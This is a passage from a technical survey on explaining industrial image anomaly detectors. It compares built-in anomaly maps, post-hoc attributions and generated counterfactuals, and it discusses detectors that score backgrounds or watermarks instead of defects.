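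That explanation makes the experiment a weaker test of one-class learning than it first appears. The watermark could become a shortcut because the training data had two labelled groups, as an ordinary classifier's would. Bertoldo and Decencière, who reran the code, describe the groups differently, with the other PASCAL VOC classes as normal, horses as anomalous, and ImageNet as outlier exposure. Under both descriptions, the detector learned from more than just normal images.

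The evidence consists of selected heatmaps, without a count of how often the watermark dominated. Bertoldo and Decencière inspected the maps by hand and saw the same flaw. Even a few examples are informative, because the score is the sum of the cells and so includes the high values in the corner. A bright corner in a gradient heatmap would not have shown whether the watermark contributed to the score.

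### Patch distances as a map

Damm, Laszkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *AnomalyDINO*, adapt PatchCore's memory bank to cases with very few normal images. Their feature extractor is DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from a large image collection without labels. It divides an image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 1,024 patches for an image of 448 by 448, and computes a feature vector for each. AnomalyDINO then measures the cosine distance from each patch to its nearest neighbour mⱼ in the memory bank,

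dₖ = minⱼ [1 − cos(φₖ(x), mⱼ)],

and averages the highest 1% of these distances to get the anomaly score. To draw the map, it enlarges the grid of distances to the size of the image and smooths it slightly. There is no training on the product. With a single normal image per category, the smallest DINOv2 model reached an image AUROC of 96.6% on MVTec AD, and with all the normal images it reached 99.5%.

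The map shows all 1,024 distances, but the score averages only about the ten largest. Suppose a defect covers two patches with a distance of 0.6 each, and the next eight highest distances are all 0.4, from background patches. The score is 0.44, and 73% of it comes from the background, although the defect is the brightest spot on the map. Changing the averaging rule changes the score but not the map. In the supplement to *AnomalyDINO*, using only the highest distance lowered the one-shot AUROC from 96.5% to 95.0% at the 448-pixel resolution.

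The supplement also includes a picture of capsules that the detector would have flagged for the wrong reason. The picture did contain a defect, but the map clearly showed that the high distances came from specks in the background. AnomalyDINO identified the defect correctly when set to discard background patches before scoring.

A map built from patch scores can't show an anomaly if every patch looks normal on its own. In one type of cable defect, a wire has the wrong colour for its position, so two of the three wires are blue when all three should be different colours. Every patch still resembles some patch of a normal cable. AnomalyDINO's AUROC for this defect was 50.2%, which is no better than guessing.

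### How much of the image a cell depends on

A built-in map shows exactly which cells contributed to the score, but it shows much less precisely which pixels determined each cell's value, because a cell's receptive field can be far larger than the area the cell occupies on the map.

Liznerski and colleagues trained networks with different receptive fields on MVTec AD. As the field grew from 53 pixels across to 243, enough to cover the full image, the pixel AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.75 and the maps became blurrier. In a similar test on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the image AUROC fell only from 0.933 to 0.924, so a detector can lose much of its ability to locate anomalies and still rank images almost as well.

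PatchCore's features also depend on distant parts of the image. Batzner, Heckler and König (2023), in *EfficientAD*, showed this for the networks that PatchCore uses by calculating how strongly each input pixel affected a single feature at the centre of the image. They built a small network in which each feature depends only on a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so a defect in one corner can't raise the values in another. However, such a network can't detect a second cable where there should be only one, because each piece of that cable looks normal. EfficientAD therefore adds an autoencoder that processes the whole image, and the autoencoder's part of the anomaly map can depend on distant pixels.

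A vision transformer has no fixed limit, because its attention layers let every patch draw on every other. Kumar and Jain (2026), in *Object Context Leaves a Halo*, measured the effect by giving DINOv2 the same pixels twice, once in the full photograph and once in a crop. In the small model that AnomalyDINO uses by default, the features of background patches close to an object shifted by an average cosine distance of 0.28 at the fifth of 12 layers, and those of patches far from any object shifted by 0.22. In untrained networks, the shift was only 0.01 to 0.02.

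The gap between near and far patches disappeared when Kumar and Jain compared patches at the same position in the image, so the evidence for this model doesn't show that objects leak into the background next to them. Cropping also changes the position codes that the network receives along with the pixels. A patch's features therefore depend on more than its own pixels, but it is unclear how much of the shift comes from neighbouring content. The figures also come from a middle layer, so they don't measure errors in AnomalyDINO's map.

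Some transformers also produce a few patches with unusually large feature vectors that hold little information about the patch's own location. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) confirms this and reports that these patches encode information about the whole image instead. They appear in the largest DINOv2 model but not in the small one, so switching to the largest model for accuracy may make the map harder to interpret.

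### Location without a property

Even a perfectly local map doesn't show what was unusual about a location. *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) demonstrates this with coloured handwritten digits, where red digits and the digit one were normal. FCDD's maps highlighted the horizontal bar of a seven and the loop of a nine, which distinguish them from a one, but didn't indicate that the colour was also anomalous. A heatmap has no obvious way to show an anomalous colour that covers the whole digit.

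*Explainable Deep Convolutional Multi-Type Anomaly Detection* (2025) extends FCDD to output a separate map for each type of defect. It trains on labelled defects, so the separate maps help only with types that someone has already labelled.

An explanation computed afterwards can be more flexible, because the analyst chooses what to divide the score among. For instance, Kauffmann and colleagues extended LRP in 2024 to divide a score among coarse and fine image patterns as well as pixels.

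### What explanations computed afterwards add and assume

Methods such as LRP and gradients can assign scores to individual pixels and work on networks whose outputs have no spatial layout. Their results depend on choices that are not part of the detector, such as the propagation rule or the reference point. When Liznerski and colleagues computed gradient heatmaps for a one-class model with dense layers, they got mostly "centered blobs" that explained little. Since that model was not FCDD, the comparison doesn't show whether the gradients or the model caused the poor heatmaps.

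Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024), in *Can I trust my anomaly detection system?*, give a clearer example of an added assumption. They trained a reconstruction detector on the hazelnuts and screws of MVTec AD and explained its errors with LIME. LIME divides an image into regions, replaces random combinations of them, and fits a simple linear model to the results. For one hazelnut with a small hole, LIME highlighted the border of the nut. When the researchers redrew the regions using the defect mask, LIME located the hole better, though still with some confusion. In another case, both LIME and SHAP marked the top of the nut instead of a cut in its shell, because the detector had reconstructed the top badly.

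Rashid and colleagues applied LIME by replacing regions of the image with the detector's own reconstruction and measuring the squared difference from the original. That difference is the sum of the squared errors in the replaced regions, so LIME can only return the existing error map, totalled by region. The detector's actual score, however, was the largest error at any single pixel. An explanation like this can look more orderly than the built-in map but reflect the detector's decision less accurately.

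### Head-to-head tests

Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues (2026) made the most direct recent comparison in *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection*, using sound recordings of an industrial wood planer. They converted the recordings into spectrograms, which are images of frequency against time, and trained a standard autoencoder and a masked autoencoder on normal operation. The masked autoencoder learned to fill in hidden parts of the spectrogram. For each model, they compared the built-in error map with five methods applied afterwards, including saliency maps (plain gradients) and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late convolutional layer to mark coarse regions.

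The faithfulness test replaced the parts that each method highlighted with the model's reconstruction and measured how far the error fell. The masked autoencoder's error map did best when it selected only the top 2% to 5% of values. But the same model's saliency map agreed best with experts' annotations of 46 faulty recordings, with an F1 score of 0.63. Grad-CAM was the worst overall.

The faithfulness result deserves somewhat less weight because an error map ranks places by how much they differ from the reconstruction, and the test then removes that same difference. An explanation that correctly traced a large error to a cause elsewhere in the spectrogram could score badly.

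Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, show how much such rankings depend on the test. They studied classifiers of defect patterns on semiconductor wafers, not anomaly detectors. They blanked out pixels in order of importance and scored how quickly the classifier's confidence fell, where lower scores are better. A method that reads a transformer's attention directly scored 0.211, while Grad-CAM scored between 0.432 and 0.525 on three other networks. But RISE, which only hides random parts of the image and measures how the output changes, scored about 0.1 on all of them. When they blurred the pixels instead of blanking them, the order of the networks reversed.

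An attention map isn't a built-in anomaly map in FCDD's sense just because it is internal to the model. In *Deciding Without Pointing*, Lee (2026) examined Clef-flash, a model that answers typed questions about an image with probabilities. A small decision head on top of a large image-and-language model produces the answer. Clef-flash detected defects on MVTec AD with an image AUROC of 0.924 without being given any normal examples. However, the head's attention map had a pixel AUROC of 0.391, which is worse than chance and far below the 0.760 from always guessing the centre of the image.

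Lee then hid every image position from the head's attention. The AUROC stayed the same and no decisions changed, because image information reached the head by another route. The underlying model's attention located defects much better, at 0.863, but got worse when the question changed. Replacing parts of the image with matching parts of a normal one showed that the decisions depended on the defect region overall, although the effect was clear in only six of the 15 products and reversed in two.

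### When to trust each kind

If a detector's score is the sum, average or maximum of the cells in its own anomaly map, that map shows where the score came from better than a heatmap computed afterwards. The analyst should use the raw cells instead of the smoothed picture and count only those that enter the score. For AnomalyDINO, that means listing the ten or so patches in the top 1% and checking how many lie on the defect.

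When a detector computes its score from its anomaly map, high values on the background are strong evidence of a problem, because they contribute to the score whatever caused them. High values on the defect are less conclusive, because they may come from glare that happens to fall on a scratch, or from something outside the patch. A more direct check is to replace the defect with the same region from a normal image and score the edited image, provided that the edges of the pasted region don't themselves look anomalous.

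A heatmap computed afterwards is most useful where the grid is too coarse or the detector has no grid. An analyst can also combine the two approaches by starting the backward pass from one suspicious cell instead of the total score, to find which pixels raised that cell's score and how far away they are. Repeating the faithfulness test with a different way of removing pixels is worthwhile before relying on the result, because Jia and colleagues got opposite rankings from blanking and blurring.

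## Explaining a score by generating the nearest normal image

A heatmap shows which parts of an image produced the anomaly score, but not what a normal image would have there. If it highlights the grain of a wood panel, for example, it doesn't show whether the stripes are too dark or too close together. A counterfactual is a version of the anomalous image changed so that the detector would score it as normal. The difference between the two images is the explanation, and it shows what was wrong with the stripes.

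Finding a counterfactual is an optimisation problem:

minimise d(x, x′) + λ s(x′) over all realistic images x′.

The distance d keeps x′ close to the original x, the anomaly score s pulls it towards normal, and λ balances the two. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) states the same problem for classifiers, but with a hard limit instead of a penalty, so x′ is the nearest realistic image on the other side of the decision boundary. For an anomaly detector, that boundary is the threshold τ. Nobody can write down the set of all realistic images, so a generative model has to approximate it.

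### Why a reconstruction is not the nearest normal image

An autoencoder redraws an anomalous image as something more normal, but its output isn't a reliable counterfactual. In *Iterative energy-based projection on a normal data manifold for anomaly localization*, Dehaene, Frigo and colleagues (2020) explain that the network learns only from normal images, so nothing in its training controls what it does with others. In their example, a small defect in a picture of a regular grid spoiled the reconstruction of the whole grid.

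For example, suppose normal images are strips of five equally bright pixels. An autoencoder that stores only the average brightness reproduces every such strip perfectly. Given four pixels at 0.5 and a defective one at 1.0, it changes all five to 0.6. An inspector would rather set the defective pixel to 0.5 and leave the others alone. That repair changes the strip by a total of 0.5, while the reconstruction changes it by 0.8. By squared distance, however, the reconstruction is closer (0.20 against 0.25), so which normal image is nearest also depends on the choice of d.

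Dehaene and colleagues start from the anomalous image itself and adjust its pixels by gradient descent on

E(x′) = L(x′) + λ‖x′ − x‖₁,

where L is the autoencoder's reconstruction loss. The second term adds up the absolute pixel changes, which favours changing a few pixels over changing many. Because the search begins at the input, it also keeps fine detail that an autoencoder would blur. On MVTec AD, it improved the pixel AUROC of four kinds of autoencoder by an average of 9.5%. For wood, one of them rose from 0.695 to 0.838. A few results got worse, including one for screws that fell from 0.983 to 0.925.

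### Several counterfactuals for one image

A detector might classify a digit as normal if it is blue or if it is a 1. A red 7 would then be anomalous. Changing its colour to blue would make it normal, and so would erasing its horizontal bar to leave a red 1. Together, the two edited images show that either the right colour or the right shape is enough for the detector to accept a digit.

A search for the nearest image would find only one of them. Suppose the red seven covers 100 pixels on a black background and its bar covers 30. Erasing the bar changes 30 colour values by 1 each. Painting the seven blue changes 200, because red has to fall to 0 and blue has to rise to 1 in each of its pixels. The search would therefore return a red digit one, and the viewer would not learn that colour mattered. If only blue digits had been normal in training, the red digit one should still get a high score,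 and a low score would mean the detector had failed to learn the colour rule.

*Reimagining Anomalies* reports almost this experiment, with digits in seven colours. Its generator G(x, α, k) takes an image x, a target score α between 0 and 1, and a number k that selects one of several "concepts". Setting α to 0 requests a normal version, and changing k requests a different one. The concepts have no names or meanings beforehand. While the generator learns, the detector stays fixed, and the training objective combines five parts:

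- The score loss penalises a gap between α and the detector's score for the generated image.
- The adversarial loss comes from a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones, while the generator learns to fool it.
- The reconstruction loss, ‖x − G(x, s(x), k)‖₁, makes the generator return an image unchanged when the target is the score it already has.
- The cycle loss, ‖x − G(x′, s(x), k)‖₁, makes the generator able to undo its own edit x′.
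- The concept loss comes from a classifier that compares the images before and after the edit and guesses k. Its guesses can only be right if different values of k produce visibly different edits.

For larger photographs, the generator works on the output of DiffEdit, which edits pictures with the image model Stable Diffusion according to a text prompt. The prompt names the normal class, such as "zebra". Using DiffEdit makes the pictures more convincing but weaker as evidence of what the detector responded to, because some of the zebra's appearance comes from Stable Diffusion's training.

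The researchers tried more than 80 definitions of normal on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs, German traffic signs and a selection of ImageNet classes. They explained a deep one-class model and two detectors that also learned from unrelated images (outlier exposure). The table gives results for one of the outlier-exposure detectors, a classifier that separates normal images from the unrelated ones. The last column comes from the first version of *Reimagining Anomalies*, in which the researchers retrained the detector with counterfactuals in place of the normal images.

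| Images | AUROC, counterfactuals against normal images | Distance from normal images, relative to real anomalies | AUROC after retraining (original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey digits, one normal class | 72.0% | 43% | 91.3% (97.7%) |
| Coloured digits | 55.6% | 56% | 80.6% (97.1%) |
| CIFAR-10, one normal class | 47.5% | 116% | 59.0% (96.0%) |
| Traffic signs | 50.2% | 110% | 90.1% (94.3%) |
| ImageNet selection | 69.1% | 85% | not reported |

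In the first column of results, 50% is ideal because it means the detector can't distinguish the counterfactuals from normal images. The second column uses the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images by their features in a pretrained network. A value of 100% means the counterfactuals are as far from the normal images as the real anomalies are. Some distance is desirable because a good counterfactual keeps whatever was already normal about the anomaly.

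In the CIFAR-10 row, the detector gave these counterfactuals low anomaly scores, yet a new detector trained on them did only slightly better than guessing. They were poor examples of the normal class, so a low score isn't enough to show that a counterfactual looks normal.

This matters for the paper's most relevant finding about irrelevant content. When ships were the normal class, the counterfactuals for the other two detectors often kept the foreground object much the same but changed the background, and the detectors accepted them. The researchers conclude that both detectors rely mainly on the background. That may well be right, and it agrees with earlier work on CIFAR-10, but these counterfactuals are weak evidence for it. One of the two detectors had an average AUROC of just 55% on CIFAR-10, so it would accept many images for no good reason. For the other, the counterfactuals were about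 three times as far from normal images as real anomalies were. The concept loss also rewards any visible difference between two counterfactuals, and with one normal class the background is easy to vary.

### Removing a watermark and nothing else

In the watermark experiment with horse pictures, FCDD's maps showed that the mark contributed to the score. A counterfactual can show whether the detector's decision depended on it. If erasing the watermark brings the score below the threshold while the horse stays in the picture, the detector would have classified the picture as normal without the mark. For the wood panel with holes, a counterfactual that scores as normal with fainter grain and all its holes would show that the detector had flagged the panel because of its grain. A counterfactual can also expose this kind of fault by adding something, such as a black border that every normal scan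 has and a new scan lacks. If adding only the border makes the new scan score as normal, the detector had flagged it because the border was missing.

Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations With Diverse Valuable Explanations* that making a face smile more is a trivial way to change a smile classifier's output, whereas changing it by altering the skin colour reveals a bias. Similarly, if filling the holes in a defective panel lowers its anomaly score, this only confirms that the detector responds to the defect as hoped, but if fading the grain lowers the score, the engineer learns that the grain affects it too.

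One such picture doesn't prove that the detector ignores the real anomaly. Suppose a horse picture scores 10 against a threshold of 6, with 5 points from the horse and 5 from the watermark. Removing either lowers the score to 5. The nearest counterfactual removes the watermark because it covers fewer pixels, and a viewer could wrongly conclude that the horse didn't contribute to the score. To check, the analyst also has to remove the horse and keep the watermark. Adding the watermark to normal pictures then shows how much it raises the score by itself.

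Bender and colleagues automate part of this for classifiers. Their method prevents each new counterfactual from altering whatever an earlier one changed, so it has to change the prediction in a different way. If the first removes a bow tie, the second must leave the tie in place and might remove a hat. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) also produces several distinct counterfactuals per image, much faster than earlier methods, and targets Clever Hans behaviour in classifiers.

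### AR-Pro and the repair of defects

Industrial defects usually occupy a small part of the picture, so a counterfactual can leave the rest alone. Ji, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *AR-Pro*, build their method on this. It requires an anomaly score that is a sum over features, plus an optional extra term:

s(x) = α₁(x) + … + αₙ(x) + β(x).

A reconstruction error has this form, with one αᵢ per pixel. AR-Pro marks a feature as anomalous if its αᵢ exceeds the 90th percentile of the values for that feature in training. A good repair x′ should then have four properties:

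1. The total score falls.
2. Outside the marked region, x′ resembles x.
3. The score of the marked region falls.
4. The score of the rest rises by no more than a set tolerance.

The third is necessary because the total could fall even if the marked region got worse.

AR-Pro generates the repair with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images in small steps and can therefore turn pure noise into a new image. This model learned from images of defect-free products. At each step, AR-Pro removes some noise, adjusts the image slightly to reduce a weighted sum of four penalties, one per property, and replaces everything outside the marked region with an equally noisy copy of the original. Ji and colleagues stress that this makes the four properties more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

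The AR-Pro paper compared its method with an unguided diffusion model on two industrial datasets, MVTec AD and VisA, using the FastFlow detector. The unguided model reversed one circuit board and removed a printed label from another, while AR-Pro preserved the orientation and the label. For screws, the average distance from the original outside the marked region fell from 432 to 10 with AR-Pro. The overwriting step probably accounts for most of that improvement, and changing the weights of the four penalties had little effect on the results.

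At least 96% of AR-Pro's repairs passed as normal in every category, but so did all of the unguided model's pictures in 13 of the 15 MVTec AD categories. A picture of a different, undamaged bottle would also pass, which is why the similarity requirement is so important.

The mask in AR-Pro's formulas comes from the detector's own scores, although *Reimagining Anomalies* describes AR-Pro as relying on mask supervision. Using the detector's scores makes AR-Pro more useful for finding scores driven by artifacts. If a detector scores the background as anomalous instead of the defect, AR-Pro will redraw the background and leave the defect, so an inspector can see that something is wrong.

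*Reimagining Anomalies* also generates counterfactuals for MVTec AD and reports that they are correct but uninformative, arguing that defect detectors are less opaque to begin with. The wood panel whose high score came mostly from its grain is a good reason to disagree. A counterfactual that fills the holes and also smooths the grain would look like a perfect repair and hide the detector's reliance on the grain.

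### Checking that the picture explains the detector

The search is designed to lower the score, so a low final score is weak evidence that the resulting image is normal. Dehaene and colleagues describe their procedure as computing an adversarial example, an input with small changes chosen to alter a model's output. Such changes may be invisible and meaningless to a person.

Pohland and Tomlin (2025), in *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals*, tested this on a competency score, which combines a classifier's confidence with an autoencoder's estimate of how familiar the image is. They lowered the score themselves, for instance by adding noise or raising the brightness, so they knew exactly what a good counterfactual should undo. On speed limit signs, gradient descent on the pixels reached the target score for 98% of images, but its changes were often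 hard to see or looked unnatural, and they generally didn't correct the fault. The FID from real images rose from 30 to 84. Gradient descent on the autoencoder's compressed code reached the target every time, cut the FID to 8.5 and often did correct the fault. Plain reconstruction looked about as realistic but reached the target for only 75% of the signs.

Restricting the search to realistic images therefore helps, but Bender and colleagues warn that a model can have meaningless local quirks even among these images. They train a smoother copy of the classifier and follow its gradients, but use the original classifier to decide when to stop. Some anomaly scores change abruptly because of how they are defined. *DCFO* (2025) deals with one of these, the Local Outlier Factor, which compares how densely packed the data are around a point and around its neighbours. A tiny change can give the point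 new neighbours and shift the score sharply.

The generator also makes changes that aren't aimed at lowering the score. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the standard method, which adds noise to the image until some details disappear and then denoises it with guidance towards the desired output. The noise may remove a faint scratch even if the detector never responded to it. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), which generates normal versions of pathological medical images, follows a common practice of suppressing the small, diffuse changes that a diffusion model leaves behind. This gives cleaner pictures but is risky when looking for artifacts, because resizing noise is also small and diffuse, and the clean-up could remove the change that lowered the score.

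In *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026) edited the features that video anomaly detectors take as input, so their counterfactuals aren't visible pictures. One network summarises a video as a graph of agents, actions and outcomes, and a diffusion model regenerates the features with parts of the graph deleted. On surveillance footage, deleting the chains that lead to an outcome lowered the AUROC of six detectors by 4.2 to 6.8 points. The study's controls were unusually thorough. Regenerating the features from the complete graph changed the AUROC by at most 0.3 points, so the regeneration itself did little harm. Deleting the same number of random parts changed the features about as much but shifted the AUROC by at most 1.5 points in either direction. The detectors evidently responded to what was deleted rather than to how much the features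 changed.

D'Amicantonio and Bondarev then trained a second generator to make the version without outcomes differ from the complete one. With it, one detector lost 42 points after random deletions but none after the outcomes were deleted. Only one of the six detectors still responded clearly more to deleting the outcomes than to random deletions. The generator had created the contrast it was supposed to measure. Even the successful version depends partly on such training. Its graph-building network had been trained to separate the same two cases, and the effect disappeared when the researchers removed that objective.

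An analyst can apply the same controls to an image. They can run the generator without guidance from the detector to measure how far the score falls through redrawing alone, and redraw a random region of the same size to test whether the location of the edit matters. Bender and colleagues add that a counterfactual's appearance should matter less than whether it correctly exposes what a model relies on, such as the background.

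## Detectors that score borders and backgrounds instead of defects

In a 2020 experiment, Kauffmann and colleagues looked for the Clever Hans effect in three kinds of detector: a KDE, an autoencoder and a deep one-class model. They ran LRP on each model and compared the heatmaps with masks of the true anomalies. Each model gave some anomalous images high scores because of pixels outside the anomaly. In the wooden panel, for example, the grain contributed more to the score than the holes did.

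### Three detectors against the masks

One of the two datasets, MNIST-C, contains handwritten digits that its makers damaged in 15 known ways, such as by blurring them or drawing a dotted line across them. The researchers could therefore work out which pixels had changed. For the other dataset, MVTec AD, they used the annotators' outlines of the defects.

The KDE compared raw pixels, and the researchers chose the γ that best fitted held-out normal images. The autoencoder compressed each MVTec AD image to 512 numbers before reconstructing it. The deep one-class model used 4,096 features from VGG-16, a network trained to classify everyday photographs. Whitening then rescaled these features so that normal images varied about equally in every direction, and the anomaly score was the squared length of the result.

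The researchers used anomalous images to tune only the deep model. They adjusted its whitening step to get the highest AUROC on a validation set that included some of these images. This tuning may explain some of the deep model's lead over the 15 MVTec AD categories, where it averaged an AUROC of 87.9%, against 63.6% for the KDE and 63.1% for the autoencoder.

To find suspicious cases, Kauffmann and colleagues defined a Clever Hans score:

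Clever Hans score = AUROC − cos(h, m), with cos(h, m) = Σᵢ hᵢmᵢ / (‖h‖ ‖m‖).

Here h is the heatmap without its negative values, and m is the mask, which is 1 on the defect and 0 elsewhere. The cosine similarity is 1 if the heatmap covers the defect evenly and nothing else, and 0 if it misses the defect entirely. A detector with a high Clever Hans score should therefore rank images well but have heatmaps in the wrong place. The table shows AUROC and the Clever Hans score multiplied by 100, as in the paper, and the last column is the difference between them.

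| Detector and category | AUROC | Clever Hans score | Similarity to the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep model, toothbrush | 96.4 | 76.0 | 0.20 |
| Deep model, zipper | 92.4 | 74.9 | 0.18 |
| Autoencoder, bottle | 95.0 | 69.1 | 0.26 |
| KDE, wood | 94.7 | 62.6 | 0.32 |
| KDE, zipper | 61.4 | 53.7 | 0.08 |

The zipper had an opening in the middle, but the deep model's heatmap was much stronger along the line where the fabric meets the white background. The bottle, photographed from above, had a large contamination at its centre, but the autoencoder's heatmap marked fine structures around the outside. The KDE's example for wood was the panel with the holes.

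These are single pictures, which the researchers picked from the three categories with the highest Clever Hans scores for each model. They prove that the fault occurs but not how often. The paper shows no heatmap for toothbrushes, which have the highest score of all, so the score is the only evidence for that case.

### What a similarity of 0.20 means

A heatmap with the same value at every pixel contains no information about location. Suppose the image has n pixels and the mask covers a fraction p of them. The sum in the numerator is then pn, the two lengths are √n and √(pn), and the similarity is

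pn / (√n · √(pn)) = √p.

The similarity score means little without the size of the defect mask, because even a uniform heatmap scores higher when the mask is larger. With a mask that covers 4% of the image, a uniform heatmap scores 0.20, the same as the deep model's heatmaps scored on toothbrush. If the toothbrush defects are about that size, the model's heatmaps matched them no better than a uniform one would. If the defects cover only 1%, a uniform heatmap scores 0.10, and the model's heatmaps scored twice as high.

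Heatmaps that are correct but sparse also get low similarity. If a heatmap evenly marks a fraction q of the defect's pixels and nothing outside the defect, the similarity is √q, so marking 4% of the defect again gives 0.20. This probably affects the highest Clever Hans score on MNIST-C, 59.7, which the deep model got on digits with an added stripe. The model detected these digits perfectly, and its heatmap marked the edges of the stripe, which are a valid reason to call the image anomalous. Kauffmann and colleagues object that it marked only those edges and where they meet the digit, although the whole border of the image had turned from black to white.

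Poor detectors can also get high Clever Hans scores. Random guessing has an AUROC of 50, so with a blank heatmap and a mask covering 4% of the image, it would score 30 even though there is no successful detection to explain. The KDE's score on zippers is its third highest among the MVTec AD categories, although its AUROC there is only 61.4.

The measure can also miss the fault it was designed to find. In the invented wood example, five sixths of the anomaly score came from the grain, spread thinly over 50,076 pixels, and the rest from the 100 pixels of the hole. The cosine similarity between this heatmap and the mask is still 0.98, because the formula squares the relevances, so the faint ones have little effect. A detector like this with a perfect AUROC would have a Clever Hans score of 2. Reporting the share of total relevance inside the mask, next to the share of the image that the mask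 covers, is safer. In the example these are 17% and 0.2%, which shows both that the hole stands out and that it contributes only a minority of the score.

A detector can be flawed even when its heatmap lies mostly on the defect. Kauffmann and colleagues studied one such detector in 2024, and its weakness appeared when they changed how they resized the images.

### Why the KDE falls back on the average image

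Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the KDE's misplaced scores to the concentration of distances in high dimensions, which reduces the score to a distance from the average training image.

Write dⱼ for the squared distance ‖x − xⱼ‖² and d̄ for the average of these distances. The KDE's score can take the form

s(x) = γd̄ − log [ (1/n) Σⱼ exp(−γ(dⱼ − d̄)) ].

This is still exact. If every γ(dⱼ − d̄) is close to zero, the approximation exp(t) ≈ 1 + t applies. The deviations from an average add up to zero, so the bracket is about 1 and its logarithm about 0. Only γd̄ remains, and the average squared distance to a set of points equals the squared distance to their mean x̄ plus the spread of the set:

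s(x) ≈ γ‖x − x̄‖² + constant.

The stripes of about 250 boards lie in different places, so they blur into a nearly even brown in the average. A board without defects but with bold grain therefore differs greatly from the average at almost every pixel.

Results on MNIST-C are consistent with this. The KDE's AUROC for digits with one kind of blur was 8.0%, so a normal digit got a higher anomaly score than a blurred one in 92% of pairs. Blurring spreads the ink and lowers the contrast, which brings a digit closer to the average image.

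The approximation requires a small γ as well as concentrated distances, because γ multiplies the remaining differences. Suppose the squared distances average 1,000 and one training image is 10 closer. With γ = 0.001, that image gets only 1% more weight than an average one, and the detector measures the distance from the mean. With γ = 1, it gets about 22,000 times as much weight, and the score depends mainly on the nearest images. The average image therefore explains the score only when γ is small, but the grain contributes to the score in both cases, because even the nearest board has its stripes in different places.

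### What a pretrained network discards

The deep model doesn't measure distances between pixels, so it needs another explanation. Its feature map φ turns a colour image at VGG-16's usual size, which has 150,528 pixel values, into 4,096 features. A small change v in the image changes the features by approximately Jv, where the matrix J contains the slope of each feature with respect to each pixel value. If Jv is zero, the score stays about the same, even if a person would easily notice v. Because there are only 4,096 features, Jv is zero for at least 146,432 independent directions v.

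Most of those directions are noise patterns that no defect would follow, so the count alone doesn't show that the network discards defects. The AUROCs for particular kinds of damage are better evidence. When the researchers made digits brighter, both pixel-based detectors recognised every one of them as anomalous, but the deep model had an AUROC of 13.7%. Its features for MNIST-C came from a network trained to tell handwritten letters apart, and brightness doesn't change which letter an image shows. On MVTec AD, the deep model beat the other two in 13 of 15 categories but got only 52.4% on the grid, where the KDE and the autoencoder both exceeded 70%.

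Kauffmann and colleagues describe this as compression. A classifier needs fewer examples if it ignores some directions, but an anomaly can occur in any direction. The same distortion can enlarge harmless differences. On the zipper, the network's features gave the fabric's edge more weight than the opening.

The tuning complicates their conclusion that the effect comes from the structure of the detectors and hardly from the data. If the fabric happened to lie differently in the anomalous validation images, choosing the whitening by AUROC would favour a setting that responds to the fabric. That would be an ordinary spurious correlation, like those that classifiers learn. The argument from structure is more convincing for the KDE, which had no anomalies to learn from.

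The autoencoder's errors instead come from what it reconstructs badly. Because the three models make errors in different places, the researchers also tried averaging their scores.

### Replacing the background

The zipper heatmap shows that the edge of the fabric contributed to the score, but not whether the detector would have missed the open zipper without that contribution. As with the watermark on the horse pictures, testing this requires two edits. One gives the open zipper a normal fabric edge, and the other closes the zipper but leaves the edge unchanged. Kauffmann and colleagues did not make these edits in 2020.

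*Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (Diaz-Bone, Caraballo and colleagues, 2026) tests six detectors on the ten object categories of MVTec AD, first on the original images and then with the products cut out and placed on randomly chosen textures. The results table doesn't name its metric, but the values look like pixel AUROC. PatchCore fell from 98.2 to 89.1 on average, and from 97.1 to 77.9 on transistors. Three other detectors lost more than 16 points on average. U-Flow lost only 1.8 and improved slightly on bottles and zippers, so a detector doesn't have to be highly sensitive to the background. PatchCore scored slightly higher than U-Flow on the original images but seven points lower on the new ones.

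These drops show that the detectors respond to backgrounds, but not that their earlier results depended on backgrounds, because a random texture is itself unusual and can raise the score of any image. It is also unclear whether the training images got new backgrounds. If they did, the detectors performed poorly despite being trained on varied backgrounds. If only the test images did, a one-class detector would be expected to score the unfamiliar backgrounds as abnormal.

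Milder changes reduce detection performance less. Diaz-Bone and colleagues also cite results for photographs of aircraft engine blades, where PatchCore's image AUROC was 75.2% under the original conditions, 74.1% with different backgrounds, and 60.1% from a different viewpoint. When they masked the background on the original MVTec AD images, the image AUROC of their base detector rose only from 98.3% to 98.5%, since the dataset's plain backgrounds leave little room for improvement.

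### Background false alarms in current detectors

Detectors from 2025 and 2026 are much better than the three models of 2020, but they still respond to backgrounds. For example, background specks would have made AnomalyDINO flag a picture of capsules for the wrong reason. In *A Feature Shuffling and Restoration Strategy for Universal Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Luo, Yao and colleagues (2026) report an image AUROC of 99.2% on MVTec AD, but still list false positives from background noise as one of their detector's two main kinds of failure. They attribute these false positives to features from a network trained on everyday photographs.

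*Template-Based Feature Aggregation Network for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports false positives from background interference on wood, screws and metal nuts. Wood fills the whole picture, so the interference presumably comes from the wood's own surface, as it did in 2020. *Multi-Flow* (2025) removes the background before training because dust on it may otherwise count as an anomaly. These warnings don't show how many errors backgrounds cause.

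Wang (2026), in *FATE*, measured the effect directly. In this detector, small networks predict the patch features in one layer of DINOv2 from those in another, and a patch scores highly when the prediction fails. A mask then reduces the weight of patches that probably belong to the background. Wang switched only the mask on and off for four products:

| Product | AUROC without mask | AUROC with mask |
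|---|---|---|
| Cable | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Circuit board (pcb1) | 98.1% | 99.2% |
| Macaroni (macaroni2) | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| Screw | 99.2% | mask disabled as unreliable |

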